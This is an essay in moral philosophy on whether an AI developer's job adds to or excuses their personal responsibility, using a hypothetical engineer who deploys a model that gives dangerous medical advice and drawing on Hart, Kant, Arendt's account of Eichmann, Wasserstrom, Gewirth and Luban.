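# Whether a developer's role adds to or excuses personal responsibility for decisions about AI

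## What can a role do to a person's responsibility?

Most people who build AI systems are employees. They work in teams, carry out other people's decisions, sign off on releases, and leave some questions to colleagues with different jobs. Philosophers and judges argued about how such a position affects the personal responsibility of soldiers, officials, lawyers and engineers long before language models existed.

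In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company tests a new model and finds that it gives some users dangerous medical advice. A review panel, which decides whether models are fit for release, approves it, and a manager tells the engineer to deploy it. The engineer does so, and a user follows the advice and is harmed. Asked why they deployed the model, the engineer would naturally reply, "I was doing my job." That reply is hard to assess because it can mean several things.

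The word "developer" covers people with very different powers. Researchers choose training methods and data, which shape a model long before anyone considers releasing it. Evaluators, like the engineer during the test, can find and report a fault but often cannot stop a release. Members of a review panel can withhold approval. Executives set deadlines, decide who sits on the panel, and can usually delay a product. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) also counts choices about a company's culture and its criteria for accepting risk as things individuals do. In the release example, somebody wrote the standard that the panel applied.

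### Duties that come with the job

*External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (Simmons, 2012) quotes the usual definition of a role obligation, which the philosopher Michael Hardimon gave in a 1994 article. On this definition, a role obligation is a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role. The role's function determines what the requirement is, and the role also gives the requirement its moral force.

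Function is an important part of Hardimon's definition of a role obligation. An evaluator's job exists so that someone finds dangerous behaviour before users do. If a manager told the engineer to leave the failed test out of the report, the instruction would come from the right person but conflict with the purpose of evaluation, so it is hard to see how it could create a role obligation under that definition. The instruction to deploy is a harder case, because putting approved models into service is plausibly part of some engineers' function.

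People have general duties whatever position they hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* gives the example of someone at a bar who knows that a stranger's drink contains poison. That person has a duty to warn the stranger because the stranger is a person whose life matters. Being nearby and knowing about the poison only makes them able to help, and anyone else who knew would have the same duty. By the same reasoning, a visitor with no job at the company who happened to see the engineer's results on a screen would have some duty to speak up.

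An employer can also be wrong about what its staff owe. Moreau, in *Morality and Role Obligations*, points out that institutions claim people have many obligations that are not real moral obligations. She sets a minimum test: binding someone to a duty and having them carry it out must both be consistent with respect for everyone's life as equally valuable. She agrees with Hardimon that role duties do not provide complete moral guidance, but thinks a person can still owe something when a weightier consideration overrides a real role obligation. For example, an engineer who rightly refuses to deploy a system may still owe the manager an explanation early enough to be useful.

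### Four senses of "responsible"

Part of the trouble lies in the word itself. In the 1960s the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart sorted out its senses with a story about a sea captain. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers, but he got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship. Doctors thought him responsible for his actions, despite rumours that he was insane. The courts held him legally responsible, and he is morally responsible for many deaths. Karin Boxer, in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, goes through the four senses that Hart drew from this:

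- Role-responsibility is having the duties that go with a position. The captain had to look after his passengers, and the engineer has to test models properly and report what the tests show.
- Causal responsibility is having helped to bring something about. Storms can have it as well as people. In the release example the approval, the instruction and the deployment all contributed to the user's injury.
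- Liability-responsibility is being open to punishment, to a claim for damages, or (in its moral form) to blame.
- Capacity-responsibility is the ability to understand what law or morality requires, to reason about it, and to control one's conduct accordingly.

Hart noticed that people do not call every duty of a job a responsibility. A soldier ordered to pick up a piece of litter has a duty to do it, but nobody would call it one of his responsibilities. Hart's best guess was that the word fits larger duties that need care over a long period. By that measure, keeping dangerous advice away from users seems to be a responsibility, like a captain's for the safety of his passengers, while following an instruction to deploy a model today seems closer to picking up the litter. An engineer who mentions only the instruction may be leaving out the larger duty.

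A company should have made clear in advance whether that larger duty belongs to the engineer, the panel or both. Porter and colleagues argue that it is unfair to give someone a role-responsibility unless it is clear, suited to the context, feasible, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of a conflict is an engineer whose task of delivering on time clashes with a moral and legal duty to make the product tolerably safe. They fault the design of the job. It seems to follow that safety should take priority over the delivery date.

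People switch between senses of responsibility without noticing. Porter and colleagues object on these grounds to a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, which would always attribute ethical responsibility and liability to people according to their role in a system's life cycle. They argue that a role is necessary but not sufficient for blame, because a system can cause harm through behaviour that no one could have expected, without anyone having done wrong. In the release example, by contrast, the engineer's test found the fault beforehand.

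Capacity is the only sense of responsibility that a job does not change. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, calls it basic responsibility and describes it as the ability to account for oneself by giving reasons. He argues that nobody can confer this ability by making a rule, or exempt a person from it. Even if a company takes the decision about release away from an engineer, it is still fair to ask the engineer why they acted as they did.

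Gardner gives the example of a man who is shoved and falls on somebody. He doesn't have to justify the fall, because falling was not something he did. But if a shout would have saved the person below, one can still ask why he kept quiet. An engineer who claims to have been a mere cog is in a weaker position than the falling man, because the engineer read an instruction, treated it as a reason, and acted on it.

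### Blame, justification and excuse

Having to answer for an act is different from being to blame for it. Philosophers usually set two conditions for praise or blame, control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with an example. John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. John is not to blame if he innocently mistook the button for a light switch.

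To be blameworthy for an act, a person might need to be aware of four things: what they are doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives to it. By this list, the engineer has a fairly weak excuse. The failed test on medical advice showed what the model did and why it mattered. The engineer could not know which user would be harmed, or exactly how, and some philosophers think blame requires a belief about the specific kind of harm that follows. Others think it is enough to believe that someone might get hurt, and the failed test would surely support that belief.

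The manager may know less than the engineer because the manager never opened the engineer's report. Most philosophers think that ignorance does not fully excuse someone who is to blame for it. John would still bear some blame if he had thrown away the operating booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button. A panel member who never received the test result therefore has a much better excuse than one who left it unread in a file.

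Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, go further. They argue that the manager is to blame for not reading the report only if the manager knew at the time that not reading it was wrong, or if the failure resulted from an earlier act that the manager knew was wrong. If they are right, people in busy organisations are to blame much less often than most people suppose. Critics reply that this view excuses too many people. For example, a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy, even though the allergy never came to mind.

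Porter and colleagues require, for control, that the person acted voluntarily and without undue pressure or duress. A manager's instruction is a kind of pressure, and whether it is undue presumably depends on what the manager threatened and what the engineer stood to lose. People who say "I had no choice" often mean that their other choices would have left them worse off.

A role affects both conditions, knowledge and control. The engineer knows about the fault because testing was the engineer's job, and an executive's position gives them more control than an engineer has. So a job can make someone more open to blame even when the duty, not to harm users, is one everybody has.

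Someone who has to account for an act can offer a justification or an excuse. A justification is a reason why the act was not wrong, all things considered. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but gives a reason for less blame, or none. Teaching notes on Hart from Pomona College give killing in self-defence as an example of justification and acting in ignorance as an example of excuse.

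The engineer could have a justification or an excuse. Suppose the model already in service gave dangerous medical advice far more often than the new one, which was the only quick replacement. The engineer would then have a justification if deploying the new model was the right thing to do even though it harmed someone, as it may have been. Suppose instead that the manager had falsely said that another team had fixed the fault and repeated the test. Releasing a dangerous model would still be wrong, but the engineer would have an excuse because they had good reason to believe it was safe.

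The next engineer who faces the same facts should do the same thing if the first was justified, but not if the first had only an excuse. In the version with only an excuse, the manager has to answer for lying. Gardner adds that even a person with a perfect excuse is giving an account of what they did, and so accepts that it was fair to ask for one.

### What "I was doing my job" can mean

There are at least four claims that the engineer might be making.

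1. The role added duties, including a duty to deploy what the panel approves.
2. The role permitted the act. This is a claim to a role permission, a moral permission to do what would be wrong for someone outside the role.
3. The role supplies an excuse. Deploying was wrong, but the engineer's place in the company limited what the engineer could know or control.
4. The role moves responsibility to the organisation, so that the company has to answer for the release and the engineer does not.

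The first claim, that a role adds duties, is an odd defence, because extra duties to test and report make matters worse for an engineer who then keeps quiet. It helps only if the job includes a duty to deploy, and even then someone has to show that this duty outweighs the general duty not to harm users. The second claim would help the engineer more, so it needs more support. In *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*, Russell (2025) distinguishes the view that a role only gives its holder more reasons to weigh from views on which it removes some reasons from consideration. Only the latter views would let the engineer disregard the danger to users.

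Some of these claims can be true together. On the additive view, a role adds duties to a person's general duties and cancels none of them. Someone who holds this view denies that roles create permissions but can still accept excuses. They can consistently think that engineers have more duties than other people and that this engineer, whom the manager deceived, is not to blame for breaking one.

A role cannot both permit and excuse the same act. If the role made deployment permissible, the engineer did nothing wrong by deploying, so there is nothing to excuse. A defence lawyer might still argue both, with one as a fallback for the other.

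The company may be a group agent, an organisation that forms judgements and acts on them in a way that makes it a possible bearer of responsibility. That alone would not excuse the engineer, because two parties can both be responsible for one outcome. Porter and colleagues argue instead that a company's moral agency is reducible to that of its members. If so, responsibility that passes to the company still falls on people, though perhaps different people.

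A role's effect on responsibility can also vary from one act to another. A role might permit the engineer to deploy the model but not excuse their silence about the test. Kant similarly thought that an officer must obey an order on duty but may criticise it in public.

Almost everyone thinks orders make some moral difference. If a manager tells an engineer to drop a piece of work promised to a colleague for Friday, dropping it is usually fine. But no one thinks a manager could make it right to poison a customer. It is hard to say where the line falls, and Sidgwick points out in *Methods of Ethics* that the usual advice to disobey immoral commands does not help. Everyone agrees with it, he wrote, but it is a tautology. People need to know "what acts there are which do not cease to be immoral" when a rightful authority commands them.

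Sidgwick rejected the suggestion that law cannot override definite duties. The duty to keep a contract is about as definite as duties get, yet people do not think they should carry out a contract if a later law forbids what it requires. He found no agreement on harder cases. Some people thought a son should not help a parent escape punishment for a crime, some thought that rule inhuman, and others would let the son look away but not assist. He could find no clear principle that people accept, apart from the utilitarian one of weighing the consequences.

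He was writing about governments, and a manager has much less authority than a legislature. An act that remains wrong when the law commands it presumably remains wrong when an employer does, though the reverse does not follow. But the question also applies to the engineer, and it can be reversed: which acts stop being immoral when a rightful authority commands them? Telling the engineer to refuse immoral orders doesn't resolve the dispute, which is about whether deploying this model is still immoral after the panel has approved it and the manager has ordered it.

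## Did Kant think that office changes what a person must answer for?

Ninety years before Sidgwick, Immanuel Kant wrote several times about what servants of the state must do and what they may say. He was one himself, as a professor at a Prussian university. On the most plausible reading, he thought that an office changes what its holder has to do at work, but that the holder still has to answer for doing it. He never set this out in one place, though, and some of his remarks on obedience seem to conflict with it.

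### "Private" and "public" reason

In *What is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant defends the freedom to argue in print. He describes immaturity as a failure to use one's own understanding without someone else's direction, and he thinks many people are comfortable with it. They rely on a book for their understanding, a pastor for their conscience and a physician for their diet. An engineer who left every moral question to a review panel would be immature in the same sense.

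Kant then distinguishes "private" from "public" uses of reason, terms that mislead modern readers. People use reason privately when they act in a civil post or office, and publicly when they write as scholars for the whole reading public. A tax official uses reason privately at a government desk and publicly when writing an article at home. A sermon is private however large the congregation, because the clergyman is speaking on someone else's instructions to what Kant calls a domestic gathering. An engineer who objects at a meeting of the entire company is also using reason privately by Kant's test.

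Kant thinks authorities may restrict the private use of reason quite narrowly but must leave its public use free. Many tasks that serve the public need people to act together without debating each step, but only free public argument can bring about enlightenment.

According to Pasquarè (2021) in *University, Republic, and Morality*, a "scholar" in Kant's sense must offer grounds that anyone could share and must speak for themselves instead of for the state. The scholar need not be an academic. The political theorist John Christian Laursen calls Kant's view a "two hats" theory because the same person obeys the law in one role and openly questions it in the other.

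### The officer, the taxpayer and the clergyman

Kant's first case is an officer on duty who receives an order. He must obey it without debating whether it is suitable or useful. Later, as a scholar, he may write about errors in military service and let the public judge them. The ban on debate is fairly narrow, because an order can be unsuitable or useless without being wicked, and the essay does not mention wicked orders.

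The taxpayer is a harder case, because here the objection is a moral one and Kant still wants the citizen to pay. A citizen can't refuse to pay a tax, and the authorities may punish an insolent complaint about it, because such complaints could spread insubordination. Yet the same citizen may publish the opinion that the tax is unjust. Perhaps it matters who does the wrong. If a tax is unjust, the government wrongs the taxpayer, who by paying mostly puts up with an injustice, whereas an officer who obeyed an order to shoot prisoners would commit one. Kant does not draw this contrast in the essay, so it is only a suggestion about how the case fits with his other writings.

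Kant gives most space to the clergyman, who must teach his church's creed because the church appointed him on that condition. He can tell the congregation what "our church teaches", give the church's proofs, and draw practical lessons from doctrines he does not fully believe. As a scholar, he is free to publish his criticisms, and Kant thinks he has a calling to do so.

None of this has to trouble the clergyman's conscience as long as the doctrines might contain some hidden truth and nothing in them contradicts inner religion. If he came to believe that something in them contradicted it, he could not carry out his duties in good conscience and, in the words of another translation of the essay, *An Answer to the Question*, "he would have to resign".

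This clause sets the limit of what an office-holder can go along with. A clergyman who merely has doubts may stay, but he must resign if he believes that the creed contradicts religion itself. The clause depends on what he believes, so he must go even if all his colleagues disagree with him. Kant does not accept the excuse that he was only reading out what the church prescribed.

Kant also limits what an institution can make people promise. He imagines an assembly of clergy who bind themselves by oath to a creed that no one may ever change. He says that contract would be void, even if parliaments and peace treaties confirmed it, because it would prevent later generations from correcting mistakes. A church can tell its clergy what to preach, but it can't permanently forbid public criticism of its creed.

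In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798) Kant sounds stricter. He calls clergymen, magistrates and physicians tools of the government and says they are not free to make public use of their learning. Laursen reads this as a retreat to the view that only professional academics may debate freely. Pasquarè replies that these passages all concern officials on duty, and that Kant nowhere forbids them to publish in their spare time. This reading fits the passages well, although it relies partly on what Kant did not say.

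The same book describes a different kind of office, that of a philosophy professor. The philosophy faculty's official function is to present the truth in public, so its professors may speak freely at work as well as in print. Kant tells the government that without this faculty's objections it would not know what was good or bad for it. An evaluator's job at an AI company is more like that post than the officer's, because evaluators and philosophy professors are both there to object when there is reason to.

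### Where obedience stops

Kant thought obeying the authorities was usually a matter of morality as well as prudence. In the preface to his *Religion* (1793), he calls the command to obey them a moral command. In an appendix to the *Metaphysics of Morals*, written to answer a reviewer, he calls it a categorical imperative, his term for a requirement that holds whatever a person wants. But there he limits the requirement, in brackets, to whatever does not conflict with inner morality.

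Kant is blunter about the limit in a footnote to *The Victory of the Good over the Evil Principle*, the third book of the *Religion*. He takes the biblical saying that we ought to obey God rather than men to mean only that when men command something evil in itself, directly opposed to the moral law, "we dare not, and ought not, obey them".

In the footnote, Kant also warns against disobeying too readily. If a civil law that is not immoral conflicts with what believers take to be a special command of God, he says they should suspect the supposed command, because no experience could show well enough that it came from God. So a private sense of mission does not entitle anyone to ignore a law. Their objection to the law has to be moral, and Kant thought people could recognise the moral law by their own reason.

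Kant also held that duties cannot conflict. Kahn (2015), in *Kant's Theory of Conscience*, cites the passage to explain why Kant does not give conscience the job of settling such conflicts. Grounds of obligation can conflict. These are considerations that would each produce a duty if nothing stood against them, and when two of them conflict, only the stronger produces a duty. For example, the engineer's promise to deploy on Friday is one ground, and the danger to users is another. If the danger is the stronger ground, the engineer has no duty to deploy on Friday and breaks none by holding back. Kant could presumably agree with Moreau that the manager deserves an explanation, but he would have to count giving one as a separate duty.

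None of this gives anyone a right to rebel, for reasons that Guyer (2025) sets out in *Morality, Right, and Responsibility*. Kant argued that people have a moral duty to leave a condition of lawlessness, so they also have a duty not to return to it. A rebellion destroys the old legal order before a new one exists, which makes it wrong even if the new order would be more just. Kant also thought that a right to resist the supreme authority was incoherent, because an authority that people could rightfully resist would not be supreme. Subjects do have "freedom of the pen", the right to say publicly what the ruler has got wrong, and the ruler has a duty to act on good criticism. Wit (1999), in *Kant and the Limits of Civil Obedience*, even argues that a duty to speak out for reform follows from respect for the law.

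Kant's texts look much more consistent if we distinguish refusing an order from resisting a government. An officer who refuses to take part in a massacre and accepts his punishment has not tried to overthrow the government.

Guyer also points out that a state can threaten its subjects with punishment and set one official to watch another, but the chain of oversight has to end with somebody whom no one else can coerce. Kant concluded that justice at that point depends on a good will. An AI company has a similar chain, although its executives are still subject to the law. A panel can check the engineers and executives can check the panel, but whoever has the last word on a release relies mostly on their own judgement and scruples.

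### Conscience as an inner court

Kant compared conscience to a criminal court inside the person. Kahn describes the procedure in *Kant's Theory of Conscience*, a later book with the same title as the 2015 paper. Moral understanding supplies the law. The power of judgement decides whether an act that falls under that law has taken place, and attributes it to the person. Reason then acquits or condemns. The best possible verdict is acquittal, which brings relief but no reward, and prosecution has no time limit.

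In Kant's court of conscience, a person judges only themselves, not whether other people blame them or would be right to. So a manager's assurance that nobody will hold the engineer responsible has no bearing on the engineer's own verdict.

The court's jurisdiction includes what people do in office. Kant compared two oaths that a state might require of its officials: a promise at the start of the year to do their duty faithfully, and a sworn statement at the end that they have done it. He thought the second would stir the conscience more. An official who has only made a promise can later plead unforeseen difficulties, but one who swears afterwards has to look back over a year of conduct in which the failures have added up.

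Kahn distinguishes a second task of conscience, which is to ask whether the person used due diligence in judging whether the act was right. Someone could therefore do the right thing and still be condemned by conscience for not having thought about it. It is unclear how much diligence is due. According to one set of notes from Kant's lectures, nobody may take an act to be right unless they can dismiss the possibility that it is wrong. Kahn remarks that this standard would make it very difficult to get anything done.

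In the last book of the *Religion*, Kant gives the example of an office-holder, an inquisitor who condemns a man to death for unbelief and sincerely thinks that his faith permits it. Kant answers that the inquisitor could be certain that killing people for their beliefs is ordinarily wrong, but could never be as certain that God had commanded an exception. He therefore acted without conscience, however sincere he was and whatever authority the church had given him.

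In a footnote to *The Victory of the Good over the Evil Principle*, Kant observes that people find a kind of security in blaming their publicly appointed teachers for the defects of the religion they grew up with. He offers this as an explanation of how people behave, not as a good defence.

### Building the additive view

These texts support the additive view, that a role adds duties but cancels none. The argument has five steps.

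1. An office creates real duties. The clergyman must teach the creed because he accepted the post on that condition, and a passer-by has no such duty.
2. Those duties have a moral limit. Kant requires obedience only in what does not conflict with inner morality, and forbids it when the command is to do something evil in itself.
3. General duties therefore still apply to people in office. If taking a post cancelled them, the moral limit would have nothing left to protect, and the clergyman would never have to resign.
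4. When an order conflicts with a stronger moral ground, the order does not produce a duty at all. The person can't say that duty required the wrong act.
5. Conscience judges the person for what they did in office and for how carefully they considered it. The order is one of the facts of the case and does not decide it.

The fourth step is not enough without the second. If the stronger ground always wins, a ground that comes from an office could sometimes win, as happens with duties to help. A nurse on duty in one ward may have to stay there even though someone in the street needs help. The additive view can allow this, because a general duty to help people never required the nurse to help everyone at once. But it can't allow an office to justify an act that is evil in itself, and the second step rules that out.

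This is a reconstruction, since Kant never states the additive view. In the 1784 essay he tells the officer to obey without mentioning an exception, and he denied that people may resist even a ruler who abuses power unbearably. His phrase "evil in itself" might also cover much less than everything a general duty forbids. Attributing the additive view to Kant means treating the resignation clause and the moral limit as the general rule, and the instruction to the officer as a rule for ordinary orders. A reader who started from the officer and treated the clergyman as a special case would conclude that Kant demanded much more obedience.

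Kant was also writing about states and churches. One of his main reasons for obeying a bad government is that the alternative is a lawless state of nature, which does not result when an engineer disobeys a manager. His case for obedience is therefore weaker when the authority is an employer, though his case for limits on obedience seems to apply fully.

### Does this ethics breed obedience?

Critics of Kant can accept all of this and still think his ethics dangerous in practice, because people brought up on it might carry out terrible orders with a good conscience. Kant teaches people to do their duty for its own sake, to distrust their inclinations and to make no exceptions for themselves. In the 1784 essay he also admires a ruler who tells his subjects to argue as much as they like, but to obey.

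Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, claimed to have followed Kant. Pauer-Studer and Velleman (2010) recount in *Distortions of Normativity* that, during his interrogation in Israel, he was indignant at a book that described him at the end of the war as clinging to the idea of having done his duty, as if to a straw. He said that duty had been a binding standard for him and that he had long since made the Kantian requirement his norm. When the court in Jerusalem asked him to explain, he gave a fairly accurate version of Kant's test, which is to act only on a principle that one could will as a universal law. He had refused to make exceptions for Jews with influential sponsors, and he regarded this as proof that he had acted from duty and against his inclinations.

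Hannah Arendt, who reported on the trial in *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, found Eichmann's appeal to Kant outrageous because, she argued, Kant's moral philosophy depends on each person's own judgement and so rules out blind obedience. She reported that Eichmann admitted that from the moment he was given the task of carrying out the Final Solution, he had known he was no longer living by Kant's principles, and had consoled himself with the thought that he was no longer master of his own deeds. Kant's clergyman could not have used that excuse, because he was free to resign and had a duty to do so.

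Arendt herself concluded that Eichmann was unable to think, by which she meant thinking from somebody else's standpoint. Pauer-Studer and Velleman quote her example. During months of questioning by a Jewish policeman, Eichmann explained at length why it was not his fault that he had never reached a higher rank in the SS, apparently hoping for sympathy.

Her answer is a good reply to Eichmann himself, since a man who knows he has abandoned a principle can't blame it for what he did next. It helps less with people who sincerely believed they were acting well, and Pauer-Studer and Velleman concentrate on these. They start from the Kant scholar Barbara Herman's point that people have to describe an act before they can test its principle. To do this, they must already notice the features that raise a moral question, such as that the act hurts or deceives someone. People learn to notice these features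 from their community. Pauer-Studer and Velleman argue that if the community teaches false descriptions, a sincere person can reason carefully and reach a monstrous conclusion.

Their evidence comes mostly from letters and diaries. Karl Kretschmer, a pharmacist who served in a killing unit in Russia, had qualms, and assured his family that he was "not shooting immoderately". He knew that killing needed a justification, but thought he had one because he believed the propaganda that Germany was fighting for its existence against a Jewish enemy. He therefore took his qualms for weakness.

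Ideology explains less about the other two men. In three months at Auschwitz, Johann Kremer, a lecturer in anatomy, attended fourteen "special actions", in which more than 10,000 people died in the gas chambers. In his diary he attacked the idea of a "Jewish science" and compared the first gassing he saw to Dante's Inferno. Yet he thought of himself as a physician on duty and a researcher, and worked among doctors who described the selection of people for the gas chambers as a form of triage. Felix Landau, who took part in mass shootings near Lvov, wrote about them as tasks in a long working day, along with clearing up the building, and took pride in being a good worker. Pauer-Studer and Velleman conclude that in both cases the standards of a job directed the men's attention to the wrong features of the situation, and they no longer noticed moral considerations.

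This does not settle whether the men were to blame. Herman told Pauer-Studer and Velleman that the perpetrators had access to a richer culture that could well have raised doubts about what the regime taught, and that this was enough to make them responsible for their false beliefs. Pauer-Studer and Velleman leave responsibility outside the scope of their paper, but they add that if a correct account of these people tends to excuse them, the usual idea of culpability may be what needs to change.

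Kant's demand for due diligence gives Herman some support. Kretschmer wrote that he did not want to think about the matter any further, and we can fault him for that even if we leave his other beliefs uncorrected. But diligence works only if a person has another description of his actions to check his own against. A doctor at Auschwitz who asked his colleagues whether selections were really a doctor's business would have heard them described as triage again.

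Kant's texts do not permit obedience to evil orders, but they rely on people to notice that an order is evil, which a workplace can make harder. The legal test of manifest illegality relies on a similar ability. Perhaps it would help to ask people outside the profession about an order, since they have not learned the profession's vocabulary.

### The engineer's position

Any job can direct attention in this way, though nothing in the release example is comparable to these crimes. "Deploying an approved model" and "releasing a model that gives some users dangerous medical advice" may describe the same act, and an engineer who uses only the first description will see nothing to examine.

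Many disagreements at work resemble the officer's. If the engineer thinks the launch is badly timed, or that the company should have built a smaller model, they may voice that objection and still deploy the model. They could also publish criticism of how the industry tests its products under their own name. Kant did not discuss confidential information, but he presumably did not expect his officer to publish the army's plans.

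The failed test is more like the clergyman's doubts. A single failure may not show much, and the panel may have seen the result and had a good reason to discount it. If the engineer honestly thinks so, they can deploy the model without being convinced that the panel was right. Like the clergyman, they should tell anyone who asks that the panel approved the model, without vouching for it themselves. They also owe some diligence, such as asking whether the panel saw the test result. That might take a few minutes, and an engineer who did not bother would struggle to defend the omission before their conscience, which Kant describes as an inner court.

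Suppose the engineer asks and learns that the panel never saw the result, but the manager still wants the model released today with an announcement that it passed every safety test. The engineer's doubt has now become a belief that deploying the model means helping to deceive people and putting them in danger. On the additive view, the instruction then no longer creates any duty to go ahead.

Whether the engineer must also resign is less obvious. The clergyman has to leave because his post requires him to go on teaching the creed. In his footnote about evil commands, Kant says that people must not obey them, but he doesn't mention giving up a post. By analogy, the engineer could refuse this one deployment and stay, if the company allows it. Like the clergyman, the engineer would have to resign once such deployments had become a regular part of the job.

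Kant gives less guidance about risk. The false announcement is a lie, and he was strict about lying. But suppose the company discloses the failed test and releases the model anyway, with a warning. Most useful products injure somebody, so it would be odd to call every risky release evil in itself. The engineer would have to judge how many people the model might hurt, how badly, and what those people would do without it, and Kant's texts on office offer almost no help with such comparisons.

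Resigning also does little for the users if another engineer deploys the model the next day. The clergyman's successor would presumably teach the congregation the same creed. Kant's remedy was to let the clergyman publish his objections, and AI researchers who resign also have to consider whether to publish theirs.

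## Can a job permit what would otherwise be wrong?

Kant thought that no office could make it right to do something evil in itself. Many lawyers believe that their profession permits things that would be plainly wrong for other people. Suppose a man has told his defence lawyer that he robbed a shop. A passer-by testifies that she saw him run out of it, and the lawyer knows this is true. But she was not wearing her glasses, and she once lied on a job application. The lawyer questions her about both until the jury no longer trusts her. Outside court, it would be disgraceful to discredit a woman who was telling the truth in order to help a robber escape punishment, but this is ordinary work for a defence lawyer, and many lawyers would say they had a duty to do it.

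### Why a lawyer might be right to attack an honest witness

The justification for the lawyer's role starts from how a trial works. A prosecutor looks for everything that points to guilt, a defence lawyer looks for everything against it, and an impartial judge or jury decides. Two people who each work hard for one side will probably find more evidence than a single official who tries to be fair to both.

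If defence lawyers attacked only the witnesses they disbelieved, a defendant's fate would depend on a guess his lawyer made before the trial, which nobody could appeal. Some lawyers would guess wrong, and innocent people would go to prison because their lawyers had not tried very hard. If lawyers did less for clients who confessed, clients would stop telling them the truth, including those who had a good defence and did not know it. So the lawyer harms the passer-by, but as part of a system that does justice better than each lawyer's own judgement would.

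In 1975 the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom called this sort of conduct role-differentiated behaviour. People in a role often put aside considerations, especially moral ones, that would otherwise be relevant or even decisive. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes on his article, *Session 25 Wasserstrom, “Lawyers as Professionals”*, give his other examples: a parent who puts their own children ahead of needier ones, and a scientist who seeks knowledge without considering what others will do with it. On this account, a lawyer who works this way is an "amoral technician", available for any lawful purpose regardless of its worth.

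Wasserstrom also considered an argument from democracy. If lawyers helped only with lawful aims that they approved of, people's legal rights would depend on what lawyers thought the law should be. Power would pass from the voters to what he called an oligarchy of lawyers.

He put the burden of proof on those who defend role-differentiated behaviour, and thought they could meet it for criminal defence because imprisonment is a serious harm, the state has vast resources, it is doubtful whether some guilty people should be punished, and a prosecutor argues the other side. He was sceptical about most other legal work, such as finding a tax loophole for a rich client, where few of those reasons apply. In a passage reproduced in *Lawyer Distinguished From Other Professionals*, he added that trying to win every lawsuit is not good in itself, as trying to cure disease is. The value of a lawyer's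 zeal therefore seems to depend almost entirely on how the rest of the legal system uses it.

### Do professions have a morality of their own?

Some people make the bolder claim that professional morality is separate from everyone else's. The philosopher Alan Gewirth examined this "separatist thesis" in 1986. *Virtuous Leadership and the Separatist Thesis* (von Eschenbach, 2023) quotes his description of it, which is that professionals have rights and duties, because of their expertise and roles, that may be contrary to those found in the rest of morality. The dispute is about whether a professional may infringe somebody's moral rights, not about special permissions such as a doctor's authority to prescribe drugs.

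Gewirth rejected the idea that professionals have a separate morality, but he thought their roles could still permit some acts that would otherwise be wrong. He held that all morality rests on the principle that everyone who acts has an equal right to freedom and well-being, because nobody can act successfully without them. In his view, an institution's rules can justify infringing such a right only if the people subject to the institution freely accepted it or its rules protect the well-being of all of them. The particular way the institution operates must also respect these rights. A judge can send a thief to prison on these terms, but the permission comes from ordinary morality applied to courts.

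In 1978, Benjamin Freedman argued that professions start from a different ranking of values than ordinary morality does. For example, a doctor must keep a patient's secret in circumstances where a friend who learned it could tell someone. Freedman rejected the idea that joining a profession is like making a promise, because a promise to do evil binds weakly or not at all.

Von Eschenbach thinks Gewirth argues in a circle, since ordinary morality ends up justifying its own violation. His test case is Marcus Luttrell, a US Navy SEAL whose squad met goat herders during a secret operation in Afghanistan in 2005 and expected them to alert the Taliban if released. Killing the herders could not have protected their own rights. Von Eschenbach says we should take the separatist thesis seriously because professional morality might plausibly permit killing them. This seems a poor example, because the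 laws of war forbid soldiers to kill civilians to keep them from raising the alarm. Anyone who still thinks killing them could have been right is probably counting the lives of the squad, a reason that civilians understand too.

Tapper and Millett raise another objection to Gewirth, a logical one, in *Is Professional Ethics Grounded in General Ethical Principles?* They point out that a general principle applies equally to both parties, while professional duties bind the professional and not the client. They conclude that professional duties can't follow from the principle. But general principles often give people different duties when their circumstances differ. For example, the principle that everyone should keep their promises requires action only from people who have made one.

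I think Gewirth has the better argument. A passer-by called as a witness is entitled to ask why she should put up with the lawyer's treatment of her. Telling her that the legal profession ranks values differently gives her no reason to accept it, but telling her that she would want the same protection if the police arrested her might.

Medicine's history also counts against separatism. Doctors once thought it right to hide a grim diagnosis from a patient, and now they don't. Von Eschenbach explains this as a change in what the profession values, but patients had an interest in knowing the truth before doctors recognised that interest.

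### Luban's test

The legal philosopher David Luban turned the demand for an outside justification into a procedure in his book *Lawyers and Justice* (1988). Wasserman (1990), in *Should a Good Lawyer Do the Right Thing?*, a review of the book, quotes its four steps. Starting from the act, someone who claims a role permission has to show that:

1. a duty of the role requires the act;
2. the duty is essential to the role;
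3. the structure of the institution requires the role;
4. the institution does enough moral good.

Luban's main example is a fictional Oxfam worker who needs trucks to get food to a starving village. She overhears the local boss who owns the trucks order a man's murder. The boss tells her she will get no trucks if she warns the victim. If she keeps quiet, she can say that her silence was necessary to get the trucks, that getting trucks is her job, that the charity needs someone to do that job, and that the charity saves many lives. Luban then puts an anthropologist in the same position. Silence is just as necessary to the research, but advancing anthropology is not worth a man's life.

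A chain like this is only as strong as its weakest link, and any of the four can fail:

- A lawyer's duty to test the evidence does not require mocking a witness's accent, so the duty gives no cover for that act.
- A police unit may expect its members to lie for one another, but policing doesn't need that duty.
- A campaign may employ someone to spread false stories about opponents, but elections work better without the role.
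- A gang's bookkeeper may do essential work with great care, for an institution that does no good.

Luban applied this to lawyers and reached a conclusion close to Wasserstrom's. He thought all-out partisanship was justified on behalf of people accused of crimes, and perhaps other vulnerable clients who face powerful, state-like bodies. In ordinary civil cases, he thought the adversary system was justified only pragmatically, because nobody has found a better way to settle disputes in a society with this history. That justification is too weak to justify much harm by lawyers working within the system. Luban called lawyers' usual plea the "adversary system excuse", but it is mostly an attempt at justification, because the lawyer denies having done wrong.

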